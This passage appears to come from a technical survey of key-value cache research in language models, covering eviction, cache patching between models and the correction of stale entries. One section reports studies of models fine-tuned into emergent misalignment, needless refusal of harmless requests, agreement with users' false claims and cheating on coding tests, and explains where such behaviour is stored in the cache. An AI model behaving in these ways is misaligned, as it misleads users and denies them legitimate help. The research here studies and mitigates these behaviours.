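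On long inputs, methods that use attention also do better than those that select only for variety. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on LongBench, a collection of 16 long-context tasks. The full cache scored 47.5. With three quarters of the entries deleted, SnapKV scored 42.1, and KeyDiff, which keeps the keys that differ most from one another, scored 29.1. Yang and colleagues' own method, CapKV, which weights the variety of the stored values by how well the keys match past queries, scored 44.9.

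Another test used 118 questions about texts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. With 90% of the entries deleted, CapKV scored 44.8 and SnapKV 42.9, compared with 44.5 for the full cache. One question is worth 0.85 points, so these three scores are too close to rank. KeyDiff scored 22.7, no better than guessing among four options. A tenth of the entries is therefore enough for many of these questions. But the question in such benchmarks usually comes at the end of the prompt, before the eviction, so methods that use attention can select entries for that question. The deleted entries might have been essential for a different question.

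### Attention now and attention later

A model's later queries may need cache entries that it has ignored so far. Molodtsov and colleagues measured this on 30 maths problems, using models that write a block of tokens at a time by filling in blanks and keep an ordinary cache of the finished blocks. They selected the entries that mattered most to one block and recorded what share of the attention to earlier text those entries received afterwards. The share was 98% within the same block, 75% in the next block and 62% four blocks later. Some of the decline comes from entries added after the selection.

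On questions that combine facts from several documents, one of these models scored 41.3 with the full cache and 31.9 with H2O, which relies on past attention. It scored 38.4 with DapQ, which estimates future queries from placeholder tokens, with slightly less memory.

### Codes that outlast their own entries

Deleting the oldest entries can also show whether information has moved into later ones. *Thinking Outside the Box*, the source of the Llama result described earlier, tested this in five models. The software keeps only the latest 512 entries, adding one for each new token and deleting the oldest without recomputing the others. The prompt states a secret code, continues with neutral filler and ends by asking for the code. The model chooses among four candidates that the prompt doesn't list, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

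The table shows accuracy over 100 trials when the code lies 2 or 10 tokens outside the final window, where the last token can't attend to it.

| Model | 2 tokens outside | 10 tokens outside |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

As a control, the models processed only the final 512 tokens from scratch, and they scored about 27% on average once the code had left the window. The answers in the main experiment must therefore come from surviving entries computed while the code was still in the cache. *Thinking Outside the Box* calls this "latent information relay".

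In a harder version, the prompt first states that the secret will follow a certain marker, and the marker and code appear 32 to 1,024 filler tokens later. When the code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the final window, Muse Glimmer averaged 95% and Mistral 54% for gaps under 512 tokens. For longer gaps they averaged 63% and 40%, and the other three models stayed close to chance.

The relay sometimes needs only one intermediate entry. A code 256 tokens outside the window is 767 tokens before the last token. A filler token halfway between them could attend to the code, and the last token could then attend to that filler token. A definition more than 512 tokens before its marker also needs an intermediate entry to reach the marker, and at the largest gap it needs at least two. Muse Glimmer's 63% therefore suggests that information sometimes passes through several entries in turn.

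The study doesn't identify which entries carry the code, or at which layers, because the researchers only counted right answers. They point out that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is gone. A right answer requires only enough information to rank the correct code above three others. Replacing groups of surviving entries with entries from a run with a different code would show where the code is stored.

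It is also unclear why the models differ. Mistral and Muse Glimmer both use sliding-window attention in their published designs, so they may have learned during training to pass information along before it leaves the window. They also differ from the other models in size, training data and numerical precision. Training two models that differ only in whether they use a rolling cache would test the sliding-window explanation.

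### Masking sentences in a reasoning trace

A model that reasons in writing fills much of the cache with its own sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much later sentences depend on earlier ones. They used 20 solutions by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to ten hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens each. Keeping a solution's text fixed, they stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

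In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, then decides at sentence 12 to check. It converts the number to 419,430 and gets 19 bits, notices the conflict around sentence 43, and explains at sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. Blocking sentence 12 had especially large effects on sentences 43 and 66. Blocking sentence 32, which contains the number 419,430, had large effects on sentences 46 and 59, where the model checks the conversion.

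Bogdan and colleagues describe these effects as direct. But the sentences in between couldn't attend to the blocked sentence either, so the model computed their entries without it. The experiment is therefore closer to recomputation than to masking at a single later token, and it doesn't show whether sentence 66 attends to sentence 12 directly or to an intermediate entry that contains information from it.

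The researchers checked the method against resampling, in which the model writes 100 new continuations with the sentence in place and 100 without it. Resampling measures the whole effect of a sentence, including how it changes the text that follows. The two measures agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because they are partly meant to capture different things. The researchers add that blocking a whole sentence puts the model in a state it doesn't normally encounter.

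They also found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check a result, and least to routine calculation. A sentence's position in the solution also affects how much attention it receives, so this is weaker evidence about which entries matter.

Later studies run narrower tests. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) blocks attention only from the first token of a reasoning step, either to the 30 tokens before it or to the whole preceding step. Blocking the 30 tokens made the vector at the first token a poorer match for the kind of step it begins. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) changes numbers in the written steps and calls a step decorative if the answer hardly depends on that step.

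Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer after each reasoning step. This probability often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that the cache entries from later steps matter little to the answer, although the study didn't remove them from the cache.

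### Agent transcripts

Agents that search the web produce much longer contexts, made up mostly of text returned by their tools. In *SideQuest*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on two sets of research questions, with contexts from a few thousand to more than 120,000 tokens. With the cache limited to 16,000 or 24,000 tokens, accuracy fell a great deal under H2O, SnapKV and R-KV, which also penalises repetition. Many runs ended in output that the software couldn't parse, so the deletions had disrupted the model's ability to write valid output as well as removing facts.

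Their own system trains the model to name the tool outputs it no longer needs, then deletes them whole. This reduced the largest cache size by 56 to 65%, and accuracy fell by at most 2% on one set and 5% on the other. One of their examples shows why current attention is a poor guide to what the model will need later. The agent opens a page to find the dates of a conference, ignores it while looking up public holidays, and needs it again at the end to cite its source. The comparison with other methods doesn't isolate this cause, though, because those methods had a fixed memory limit and deleted scattered tokens.

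Deleting a page leaves later entries that the model computed while the page was visible, and those entries may still supply what the model needs. In a stricter test, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, replaced tool outputs older than five turns with placeholder text, so the model's later input no longer contained them. The agent kept its own reasoning and could reopen pages.

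| Model and test | All outputs kept | Old outputs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B on BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9% | 74.6% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b on GAIA | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Tool outputs made up over 85% of the text in the Qwen models' transcripts, but the models gave them much less attention than they gave their own reasoning, and attention to them fell sharply after the most recent turns. Losing old outputs often did no harm and sometimes improved accuracy. Part of Qwen3.5-35B's gain came from extra searching, however, since it also made about 53 more tool calls per question. When the strongest models lost accuracy, it was probably because they were still using some of the old outputs.

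In long contexts, researchers delete whole documents and count correct answers, which doesn't show which cache entries an answer depends on. The sentence-masking experiments stop at about 4,200 tokens and the secret-code prompts at about 2,000. Masking one position at a time in a 100,000-token transcript would take 100,000 runs, and most would probably show no effect, because agents copy what they find into their own notes, as in Cai and Cai's logs, so a copy would remain. A useful experiment would have to remove every copy of a fact together, or choose facts that the agent read but never wrote down.

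## Fine-tuned behaviour carried by prompt entries

Most of the experiments so far change the text or the cache, but not the model's weights. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights, so the same prompt produces different cache entries. The new weights also act on every token the model generates. If a model learns to always answer in German, it might encode the prompt differently, so that the stored entries already push the answer towards German, or it might encode the prompt much as before and generate different words from it. In October 2026, Loos and Eberle separated these two effects by exchanging cache entries between a model and its fine-tuned version.

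The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each one a trained correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Some of the fine-tuned models showed emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to a version of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned on insecure code.

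### Exchanging entries in both directions

Loos and Eberle copied entries from the fine-tuned model into the original one (the base model) to test whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, and in the other direction to test whether they are necessary. They did both at three levels of coverage:

- Every prompt entry except the last token's. The receiving model processes that token itself and writes all later entries.
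- The whole prompt.
- The whole prompt and the answer. Both models process each new token. The receiving model chooses the next word, and the other model supplies the entry that later tokens will read.

At the third level, the receiving model's weights act only on the current token, and everything it reads from earlier positions comes from the other model.

Loos and Eberle trained each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, on 12 tasks of three types. In Qwen3.5-4B, most of the copied state is recurrent.

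| Type | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Conventions | To answer in German; to write without capital letters; to refuse harmless requests; to reason step by step when told to give only a number |
| Dispositions | To give misaligned answers, after training on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice (three tasks); to agree with a user's false claims |
| Capabilities | To turn shipping records into a structured format; to parse sentences into labelled trees; to transcribe Georgian words phonetically; to do the same for Hungarian |

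They used 43 to 150 test prompts and sampled 20 answers to each. Simple programs scored the conventions and capabilities, and another language model judged the dispositions.

### What moved with the cache

When the base model was given the fine-tuned model's prompt entries, it usually followed the fine-tuned conventions, although writing in lower case reached only about 48% on Qwen2.5. When the fine-tuned model was given the base model's entries, most of the conventions disappeared, even though the fine-tuned weights still generated every word of the answer.

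Dispositions also transferred, but this took more of the cache. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the base model gave none. With the fine-tuned model's entries for both the prompt and the answer, the base model reached 4.8%, two thirds of the full effect. However, the rates are low and each prompt contributes 20 answers, so a few prompts could account for much of the difference between 4.8% and 7.2%. Agreement with false claims also depended strongly on the entries for the answer.

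Capabilities generally did not transfer to the base model through the fine-tuned model's entries, although phonetic transcription transferred partially. The parsing task uses 117 labels for a speaker's intent and 77 for details of the request, which appear only in the training data. The base model could not produce these labels from the fine-tuned model's entries. The fine-tuned model mostly kept its skills when it read the base model's entries for the prompt.

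Parsing broke down when the base model also supplied the entries for the answer. Between 17% and 41% of the answers then got stuck repeating a label or a closing bracket. The fine-tuned model can parse a sentence from the base model's encoding of it, but it apparently needs its own encoding of the tree it has written so far. Patched answers otherwise stayed about as coherent as unpatched ones in the tasks that Loos and Eberle checked.

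The split between the types is probably real, though scoring may exaggerate it. A parse or a shipping record counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so a base model that had picked up half of the format would still score zero. But a comparison of next-token probabilities, which doesn't depend on exact matches, also showed the capabilities staying closer to the base model.

### Sufficient and relied upon

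The two directions test whether the fine-tuned model's cache is enough to make the base model show the behaviour, and whether the fine-tuned model relies on that cache.

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cache is sufficient | German, refusal, lower case, misalignment, agreement with false claims; step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
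| Cache is not sufficient | Misalignment on the Qwen models, if the last prompt token's entry is left out | Structured records, parsing, Georgian, Hungarian |

Most behaviours fall in the top-left cell, where the cache carries the behaviour, or the bottom-right cell, where the weights produce it during generation. The top-right cell is less informative than it looks, because the base version of Llama already reasoned step by step at a noticeable rate.

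Loos and Eberle suggest that the fine-tuned entries switch on something the base model can already do, much as steering does. This fits the tasks, since a base model can write German or refuse a request when prompted, and explicit prompting can match fine-tuning on all four conventions. The base model cannot, however, use a label it has never seen. The result covers only ordinary fine-tuning, which may write less into the cache than the cache could hold. Other researchers have trained cache entries specifically to carry reasoning skills.

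### A few pivotal positions

To find out which entries matter, Loos and Eberle copied the cache one token at a time from the start of the prompt. At each step they scored how close the receiving model's predictions were to each of the two original models:

$$s=\frac{D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{base}}+D_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence between the patched model's next-token probabilities and those of the named model. If the patched model's divergence is 0.3 from the base model and 0.1 from the fine-tuned model, the score is 0.75. Divergences of 3.0 and 1.0 give the same score, so the score can't distinguish a patched model that stays close to the fine-tuned model from one that is far from both.

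On Qwen2.5, copying the entries for the system prompt, the fixed text at the start of a conversation ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."), sharply raised the score for several behaviours. The jumps came at some chat-template tokens and at the word "Qwen" with its comma. Copying the entries for the user's message added little. Copying those for the template tokens after the message, especially the last token of the prompt, raised the score again, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for dispositions.

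Qwen3.5 ran without a system prompt. When the state copied from the fine-tuned model covered everything up to the end of the user's message, the score for conventions and dispositions was only 0.02 to 0.17. Nearly all of the shift came from the nine template tokens that followed. The copied state in this model includes a recurrent summary of the whole message, but it had little effect until the template tokens were included.

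Loos and Eberle propose that the behaviour ends up at the pivotal tokens because those tokens are the same in every training example. A changed entry at a word in one user's question improves answers only to questions with that word, while a changed entry at a token in every conversation improves all the training answers at once. The causal mask prevents entries in the system prompt from depending on the question, so whatever fine-tuning writes there applies equally to every question. Entries at template tokens after the message can reflect what the user asked, which may be why dispositions such as agreeing with a false claim depend on them more.

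The experiments show where the effects are but don't test this explanation. Template positions may simply be influential in any chat model. Earlier studies found that models anchor refusals there, and attention sinks form at the first tokens of ordinary text. Fine-tuning on examples that each had a different system prompt and template would test the explanation directly, because no position would hold the same token in every example. If the jumps remained in the same places, repetition in the training data could not be the cause.

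### The piggyback hypothesis

Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2026 that emergent misalignment spreads by "piggybacking" on parts of the conversation that stay the same whatever the user asks. Loos and Eberle report that, in that work, replacing the cache entries before the user's question with the base model's made misaligned models behave normally again. The same replacement made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones, so the mechanism isn't specific to harmful behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the keys and values at template positions close to the base model's, the unwanted behaviour spread less. This is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than patching a finished model, because the penalty limits how much training can change the keys and values at those positions.

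In a follow-up paper, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts, then tested them under other system prompts. Some behaviours spread to other prompts and others didn't. When Llama learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 60% of its answers under that prompt and in 51% under others. When the training prompt was a "playful mentor" persona, the gap between that prompt and others was about 62 percentage points.

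A further experiment replaced the residual vectors of a fine-tuned model at one layer with those of the original model. Behaviours tied to their training prompt weakened more when the replacement covered the system prompt and the header of the user's turn. Behaviours that had spread beyond it weakened more when the replacement covered the assistant header, the template tokens just before the answer. This pattern is a correlation across models, and for cheating on coding tests the assistant header mattered more in most models.

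Emergent misalignment spreads by definition, so this result suggests that entries at the end of the prompt carry it. The earlier experiment, however, repaired misaligned models by replacing entries before the question. The two findings are compatible because the assistant header attends to the system prompt, so clean entries early in the prompt can change the entries that the fine-tuned model computes for the header. In Loos and Eberle's tests, the last prompt token had a large effect on dispositions, which fits the follow-up.

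*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that misbehaviour spreads because the general version is more stable and more efficient than one confined to the training domain, which models can also learn. This explains why training favours a broad solution, while the piggyback hypothesis concerns where the model stores it, so both could be right.

### Stronger training

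Loos and Eberle trained their main models with a low learning rate (the size of each weight update) and one pass through the data. They repeated the German task on Qwen2.5 with other settings, copying every prompt entry except the last.

| Training | Learning rate | German answers with the base model's entries |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 (default) | About 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
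| All weights | 0.000001 | About 0% |
| All weights | 0.00001 | 60 to 62% |
| All weights | 0.00003 | 97% |

With stronger training, the fine-tuned model no longer needed its own cache. Training all the weights had roughly the same effect as LoRA at eight times the learning rate. A higher rank made the model less dependent on its cache only when the learning rate was also high.

In the reverse transfer, the fine-tuned model's entries made the base model answer in German 78 to 97% of the time at every LoRA learning rate in this series. But when all the weights were trained at the strongest setting, the fine-tuned model answered in German at least 97% of the time, while its entries made the base model do so only 21% of the time. Capabilities stayed in the weights at every setting. So a fine-tuned model depends on its prompt entries after light training, and those entries are enough to change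 the base model across a wider range of training.

### Sharing a cache between model variants

A company that runs several fine-tuned versions of one model could save time by processing a shared document once and giving every version the same cache. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B and a LoRA adapter trained on maths problems. The adapter solved 54.4% of 500 GSM8K problems with its own cache and 49.8% with the base model's. A second adapter, trained from a different random start, lost only 0.8 points, which was within the margin of error. Most of the skill remained, as Loos and Eberle's results on capabilities would predict. In a separate question-answering test on 8,000-token contexts, sharing the cache cut the time to first token from 486 to 30 milliseconds, but answer quality fell from 72.5 to 67.9 points.

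*DroidSpeak* (2024) found larger losses when one variant used another's whole cache, but only a few layers were sensitive, so a system can recompute those and reuse the rest.

The cache also carried a response convention in a much larger model, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave the model a list of records and an instruction to return only the value for a given key. The base version, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, usually restated the question and scored 0%. When it used the trained version's cache entries for the list and the instruction, it scored 91% on prompts of 2,000 tokens and 35% on prompts of 32,000. Because these entries included the records, the gain may come partly from better-encoded records.

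Systems can also mix caches by accident. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that several shared stores look up entries by the prompt's text and the model's name, but not by the adapter that produced them. In their tests, one adapter reused another's entries without an error message, and accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64. Sharing a cache between variants can therefore introduce unintended behaviour or remove behaviour that developers trained in, including safety behaviour.

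*ICaRus* (2026) avoids the mismatch by freezing the part of the model that writes the cache and fine-tuning only the part that predicts the next token, so all variants produce identical entries. Fine-tuned behaviour then has to come from the predicting part alone. These models match ordinarily fine-tuned ones on task accuracy, but the tests mostly leave out conventions and dispositions, which ordinary fine-tuning tends to store in the cache.

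## Correcting, removing and moving stored entries

Variants of one model can share a cache as long as the text stays the same. When part of the text changes, any entry computed from the old version becomes stale, even for the model that computed it. Suppose a customer-service prompt gives an account's role as "verified admin" near the start, and the role then changes to "suspended user". The entries before the role are still correct because they never depended on it, and Li measured a difference of exactly zero there. The role's own entries are wrong, and so are nearly all the entries after it. The words after the role haven't changed, but the model computed their entries while attending to the old role.

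Reprocessing the prompt from the new role onward would correct all of these entries, but then a one-word change near the top of a long prompt would take almost as much computation as a new prompt.

Li and colleagues, who built the erasing method *KVEraser*, call stale entries over-conditioned because they reflect text that is no longer in the prompt. Entries that software has moved from elsewhere into a new prompt are under-conditioned, because the model computed them without the text that now comes before them.

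### Four remedies

Software can deal with the changed role in four ways:

- **Overwriting.** The model processes only the new role, using the unchanged entries before it, and the new keys and values replace the old ones. All later entries stay stale.
- **Masking.** The software blocks attention to the old role. Later entries stay stale, and the model has to find the new role somewhere else, such as in a later record.
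- **Rebuilding.** The model processes the new role and everything after it again, which leaves nothing stale.
- **Appending a correction.** The cache stays as it is, and the model processes an extra line near the end, stating that the role has changed and that the new value overrides any earlier one.

Li compared all of these except masking on eight decision tasks. Qwen3-8B answered directly, without written reasoning.

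| Method | Right decisions | Share of the prompt processed again |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old cache | 0% | 0% |
| Overwrite the changed field | 0% | 0.6% |
| Append a correction | 100% | 12.0% |
| Overwrite and append | 100% | 12.6% |
| Move the field to the end of the prompt | 100% | 5.2% |
| Process the whole prompt again | 100% | 100% |

Moving the field to the end takes the least computation of the methods that work, but the application has to know in advance which fields will change and write its prompts accordingly.

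Overwriting fails here because the model's answer depends on later entries, which are still stale. As in the earlier test, overwriting works if Qwen3-8B reasons in writing first (1.00, against 0.00 without reasoning). In another test, Li changed one fact in a stored user profile, overwrote only that fact's entry and let the models reason. The Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters were right 92%, 99%, 100% and 98% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, appending a correction worked better than overwriting.

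### How reliable an appended correction is

The wording of the correction mattered little. Repeating the new value, labelling it as an update and declaring that it overrode the old value each brought the probability of the safe action close to 1. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability to 0.81. Li takes this as evidence that the stale entries hold a finished conclusion. But Li also reasons that a bare restatement would be enough if the entries held only copies of the field, and it was enough here.

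Appending a correction leaves all the stale entries in place, so errors could build up over a long session. Li tested this by switching a clearance level back and forth on each of 28 turns, appending a correction each time without rebuilding the cache, and comparing the result with a fresh pass over the same text, corrections included. The next-token scores stayed similar throughout, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 to 0.999, and the two caches led to the same decision 79 to 99% of the time. This shows that the stale entries did not cause growing harm over those 28 turns. It doesn't show that the models followed the corrections, because the fresh pass itself was right only 52 to 82% of the time.

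The main advantage of corrections is that they keep the earlier cache usable. On a server handling an 8,066-token policy, the software found 98.5% of the prompt in its cache when the update was sent as a correction, and 1.0% when the policy itself was edited. With corrections, 90% of requests received their first word within 0.09 to 1 second, depending on the load, compared with 22 to 55 seconds without them.

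The model must still follow the newer of two visible statements, and over long histories some models often fail to. *Positions Are Not Facts* includes a test on lists of facts with accumulated updates, 39,000 to 80,000 tokens long. With the whole history visible, Qwen3.8-27B answered 90.1% of 373 questions completely and correctly, and Gemma 4 26B did so for 29.5%. Gemma gave the outdated value in 176 cases. The paper also notes that Cai and Cai found that appended corrections interfered with answering questions about the past.

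### Rebuilding only part of the text

Mao and colleagues looked for a small set of entries worth rebuilding. Their documents contain a record that gives a subject the alias A or B, followed by a table with a value for each alias. Changing the alias from A to B changes the answer from 4471 to 8730 but leaves the table the same. The methods all rebuilt the alias and 32 later positions, and differed only in how they chose the 32. The results table shows how much of the gap between the stale cache and a clean one each method closed.

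| Positions rebuilt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 32 directly after the edit | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Those the question attends to most | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Those whose entries differ most in layer 2 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| The nearest delimiters and similar tokens | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random positions | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Scattered positions did badly because, as in the comparison with transplants, rebuilt entries picked up the old alias again from stale neighbours. In an unbroken run, each rebuilt entry can draw on corrected entries just before it. The run also has to reach the text that depends on the edit. A run of eight positions recovered at most 0.11, while a run of 64 recovered everything in all three models. When Mao and colleagues moved the table 250 tokens further away, a run of 32 recovered only 0.01 to 0.09. The repair is 13 to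 21 times faster than processing the whole document again when the dependent text is close by, but the software needs some way to find dependent text that is further away.

The poor result for delimiters seems to conflict with Li's finding that conclusions are stored there, but Mao and colleagues chose the delimiters nearest the edit, while Li chose the positions with the largest measured effect. The questions also differed, since Mao and colleagues tested lookups and Li tested decisions under a rule. Li also tried rebuilding only the most influential positions. About four were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters, but a model with 4 billion needed more than 64, so Li calls the method unreliable.

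*Positions Are Not Facts* supports the point about distance with a test on Qwen3-4B. The test hid outdated records from the model, then replaced some of the later entries with clean ones from a fully rebuilt cache. Full rebuilding had cut the model's accuracy on questions about the past from 74.0% to 32.7%. Replacing only the first 30% of the later entries left accuracy at 75.2%, while replacing a random 30% lowered it to 67.2%. Most of what the model still used from the old records was therefore stored beyond the first 30%.

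### Compensating for stale entries

Li and colleagues leave the stale entries unchanged and try to cancel their effect. To erase a passage, they replace its own entries with the same number of new ones. A copy of the model with a small trained adapter computes the new keys and values from the passage and the text before it. During training, the ordinary model answers questions using the altered cache, and the adapter learns to make those answers match the ones the model gives when the text never included the passage.

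The amount of computation depends on the length of the erased passage, not on how much text follows it. As contexts grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, this method's running time rose by 29.6%, while that of full rebuilding rose 17.6-fold. On the task the adapter was trained for, accuracy nearly matched that of full rebuilding. On unfamiliar question-answering and tool-choice tasks, the method did better than the other shortcuts, and full rebuilding took 2.9 to 10.7 times as long.

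This kind of erasing changes the model's behaviour but leaves the later entries as they were, so whatever they stored about the passage is still in the cache. Deleting private data from a cache would require rebuilding those entries. The method also needs training for each model.

### Hiding the old record

Masking a record that a newer one replaces can hide information the newer one depends on, though masking otherwise seems well suited to this case because it needs no recomputation of old text. In one task from *Positions Are Not Facts*, a first record gives a duration of 12 hours and a second changes it with "18; use the earlier unit". The right answer is now 18 hours, but only the old record mentions hours.

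The experimenters gave eight models 60 such updates and hid the whole old record. They measured preference as the log probability of the new answer minus that of the old one. This difference rose in all eight models, by 7 to 23 natural-log units more than when they hid the same number of irrelevant tokens, but six of the models gave fewer complete answers.

The difference between the new and old answers' log probabilities can rise even when the new answer, which is the right one, becomes less likely. Suppose the new answer's log probability falls from −1 to −3 and the old one's from −2 to −14. The difference rises from 1 to 11, although the new answer is now about seven times less likely. The experiment showed a similar pattern. Compared with hiding irrelevant tokens, hiding the record lowered the new answer's average score in seven of the eight models, and lowered the old answer's average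 score by more in all eight.

Of the 198 lost answers, 95 had a missing, vague or wrong unit. The other 103 came from two Gemma models that gave the complete quantity and then kept generating text until they reached the length limit, often including statements that something was missing. Those two models could still produce the unit because each attribute in the task always had the same unit, so the word "duration" was enough to predict "hours". Qwen3.8-27B kept all 60 answers, perhaps for a different reason. It is a hybrid model, and the mask covered only its attention layers, so its recurrent state still contained the old record.

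Hiding only the number and leaving the unit visible kept all 60 answers complete in every model. Rebuilding the history without the old record did far worse in Qwen3-32B.

| Treatment of the old record | Complete answers |
|---|---|
| Hide only the number | 60 of 60 |
| Hide the whole record | 36 of 60 |
| Delete its entries and close the gap | 40 of 60 |
| Delete its text and rebuild what follows | 3 of 60 |

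The model could not attend to the old unit in any of the last three rows. In the second and third, however, it had computed the later entries while the unit was visible. Those entries evidently helped it supply the unit, and rebuilding removed that help.

### Why one position is not one fact

These experiments contradict the assumption that software can update a fact by changing the entry at its position. A single record can support several facts. For example, the record "12 hours" contains an outdated number and a unit that is still valid, and it is also the right answer to a question about the original agreement. Information from one record also spreads into many later entries.

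The questions about Abe Sapien's creator showed this spread. Rebuilding the later entries at fixed positions lowered the three models' scores on questions about the past by 20 to 41 percentage points, while moving the existing entries barely lowered them.

After the experimenters deleted the old records and rebuilt the history, Qwen3-4B wrongly gave the current value for 40.7% of the questions about the past. It made this mistake about 10% of the time when they only hid the records, and 2% of the time when everything was visible. The later entries apparently helped the model tell the old version from the new one.

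Some old records remain useful even though a simple rule would treat them as outdated. If a person in a story drops a ball in the kitchen and then leaves, their earlier move to the kitchen still shows where the ball is. At 32,000 tokens, hiding all but each person's latest movement cut Qwen3-32B's correct answers about past object locations from 40 in 100 to 15. With a rule that also kept the movements needed to locate objects, it answered 39 correctly. In a test on edited Wikipedia articles, hiding every earlier version of an article reduced Qwen3.8-27B's complete answers from 68.3% to 14.1%, while hiding only the passages that editors had changed reduced them only to 66.2%. Nearly all of the Wikipedia questions were about past versions or the changes between them, so they favour keeping old text.

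Removing outdated records can help a model answer questions about the present. On the long lists of facts, hiding these records raised Gemma's complete answers from 29.5% to 49.6%, and deleting them and rebuilding the cache raised them to 71.3%. For Qwen3.8-27B, which had rarely given outdated answers, hiding the records lowered complete answers from 90.1% to 80.4%. Many of these losses occurred because the model searched the records repeatedly until it ran out of space. Deleting the records and rebuilding the cache raised its complete answers to 95.2%.

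A system can keep two caches, since no single treatment suits both kinds of question. When the experimenters used the full cache for questions explicitly about earlier records and the rebuilt cache for the rest, accuracy was 4.5 to 6.6 points higher than with the best single cache. Keeping both doubles much of the storage, and the method relied on a fixed phrase in the questions to identify their time frame.

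Finding the outdated record is a further problem. Comparing stored keys identified records about the same subject and attribute in 20 of 22 model variants, but comparing stored values with a fixed distance measure distinguished replacements from other pairs of records no better than chance. A trained classifier did much better when the model had processed both records together, so the cache can hold that information in a form that a simple comparison does not detect. Even with the correct labels, hiding whole records lost answers about the past. In natural text, masks chosen by a text classifier showed no clear advantage over random masks at the same rate.

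### Moving a segment computed elsewhere

Software can also reuse entries by moving them. Many prompts contain the same policy, manual or retrieved document at different places, and the model could process that text once and reuse the entries wherever it appears. Li calls such a saved segment a skill and inserts it in four steps:

1. The model processes the segment alone, from position 0, and the software saves its keys and values.
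2. When a new prompt needs the segment at position 500, the software rotates every saved key by a further 500 positions' worth. The values stay as they are.
3. It splices the entries in after those of the text that comes first.
4. The model recomputes the first token or first few tokens of the segment in their new place, which Li calls seam repair, and then processes the rest of the prompt as usual.

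Without the second step, each key would score as if it were still at its old position, so a token moved 500 positions forward would appear 500 positions further back than it is. In one of Li's tests, a moved segment led to the same decision as full processing 78% of the time with rotation and 18% without. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) saves the keys before rotation and rotates them on loading, which has the same effect.

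None of this is necessary when the segment stays at the start of the prompt, where loading its entries gives the same result as processing the text. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) tested this with 700 questions on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found no difference in the answers. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) lists the conditions for a match: the same tokens from the very beginning, the same weights, continuing positions, the same attention masks and the same settings for the rotary encoding. It also proposes a personal assistant that would save each past conversation this way and question each one separately, but how well the assistant answers hasn't yet been measured.

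A segment placed in the middle of a prompt breaks the first condition. Rotation corrects its position, but the model computed the entries without the text that now comes before them.

### When the missing context matters

In Li's tests, the missing context did little harm. Across twelve models, next-token scores after splicing had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.999 with those after full processing. In a test with 108 cases, models given a spliced segment called the right tool 97 to 100% of the time. Li also spliced in recorded conversations with a median length of about 19,700 tokens and asked 1,540 questions about them. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of full processing in three Qwen3 models and fell by 2.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B. For a 32,000-token segment, splicing cut the time to the first word about 14-fold on a model with 8 billion parameters.

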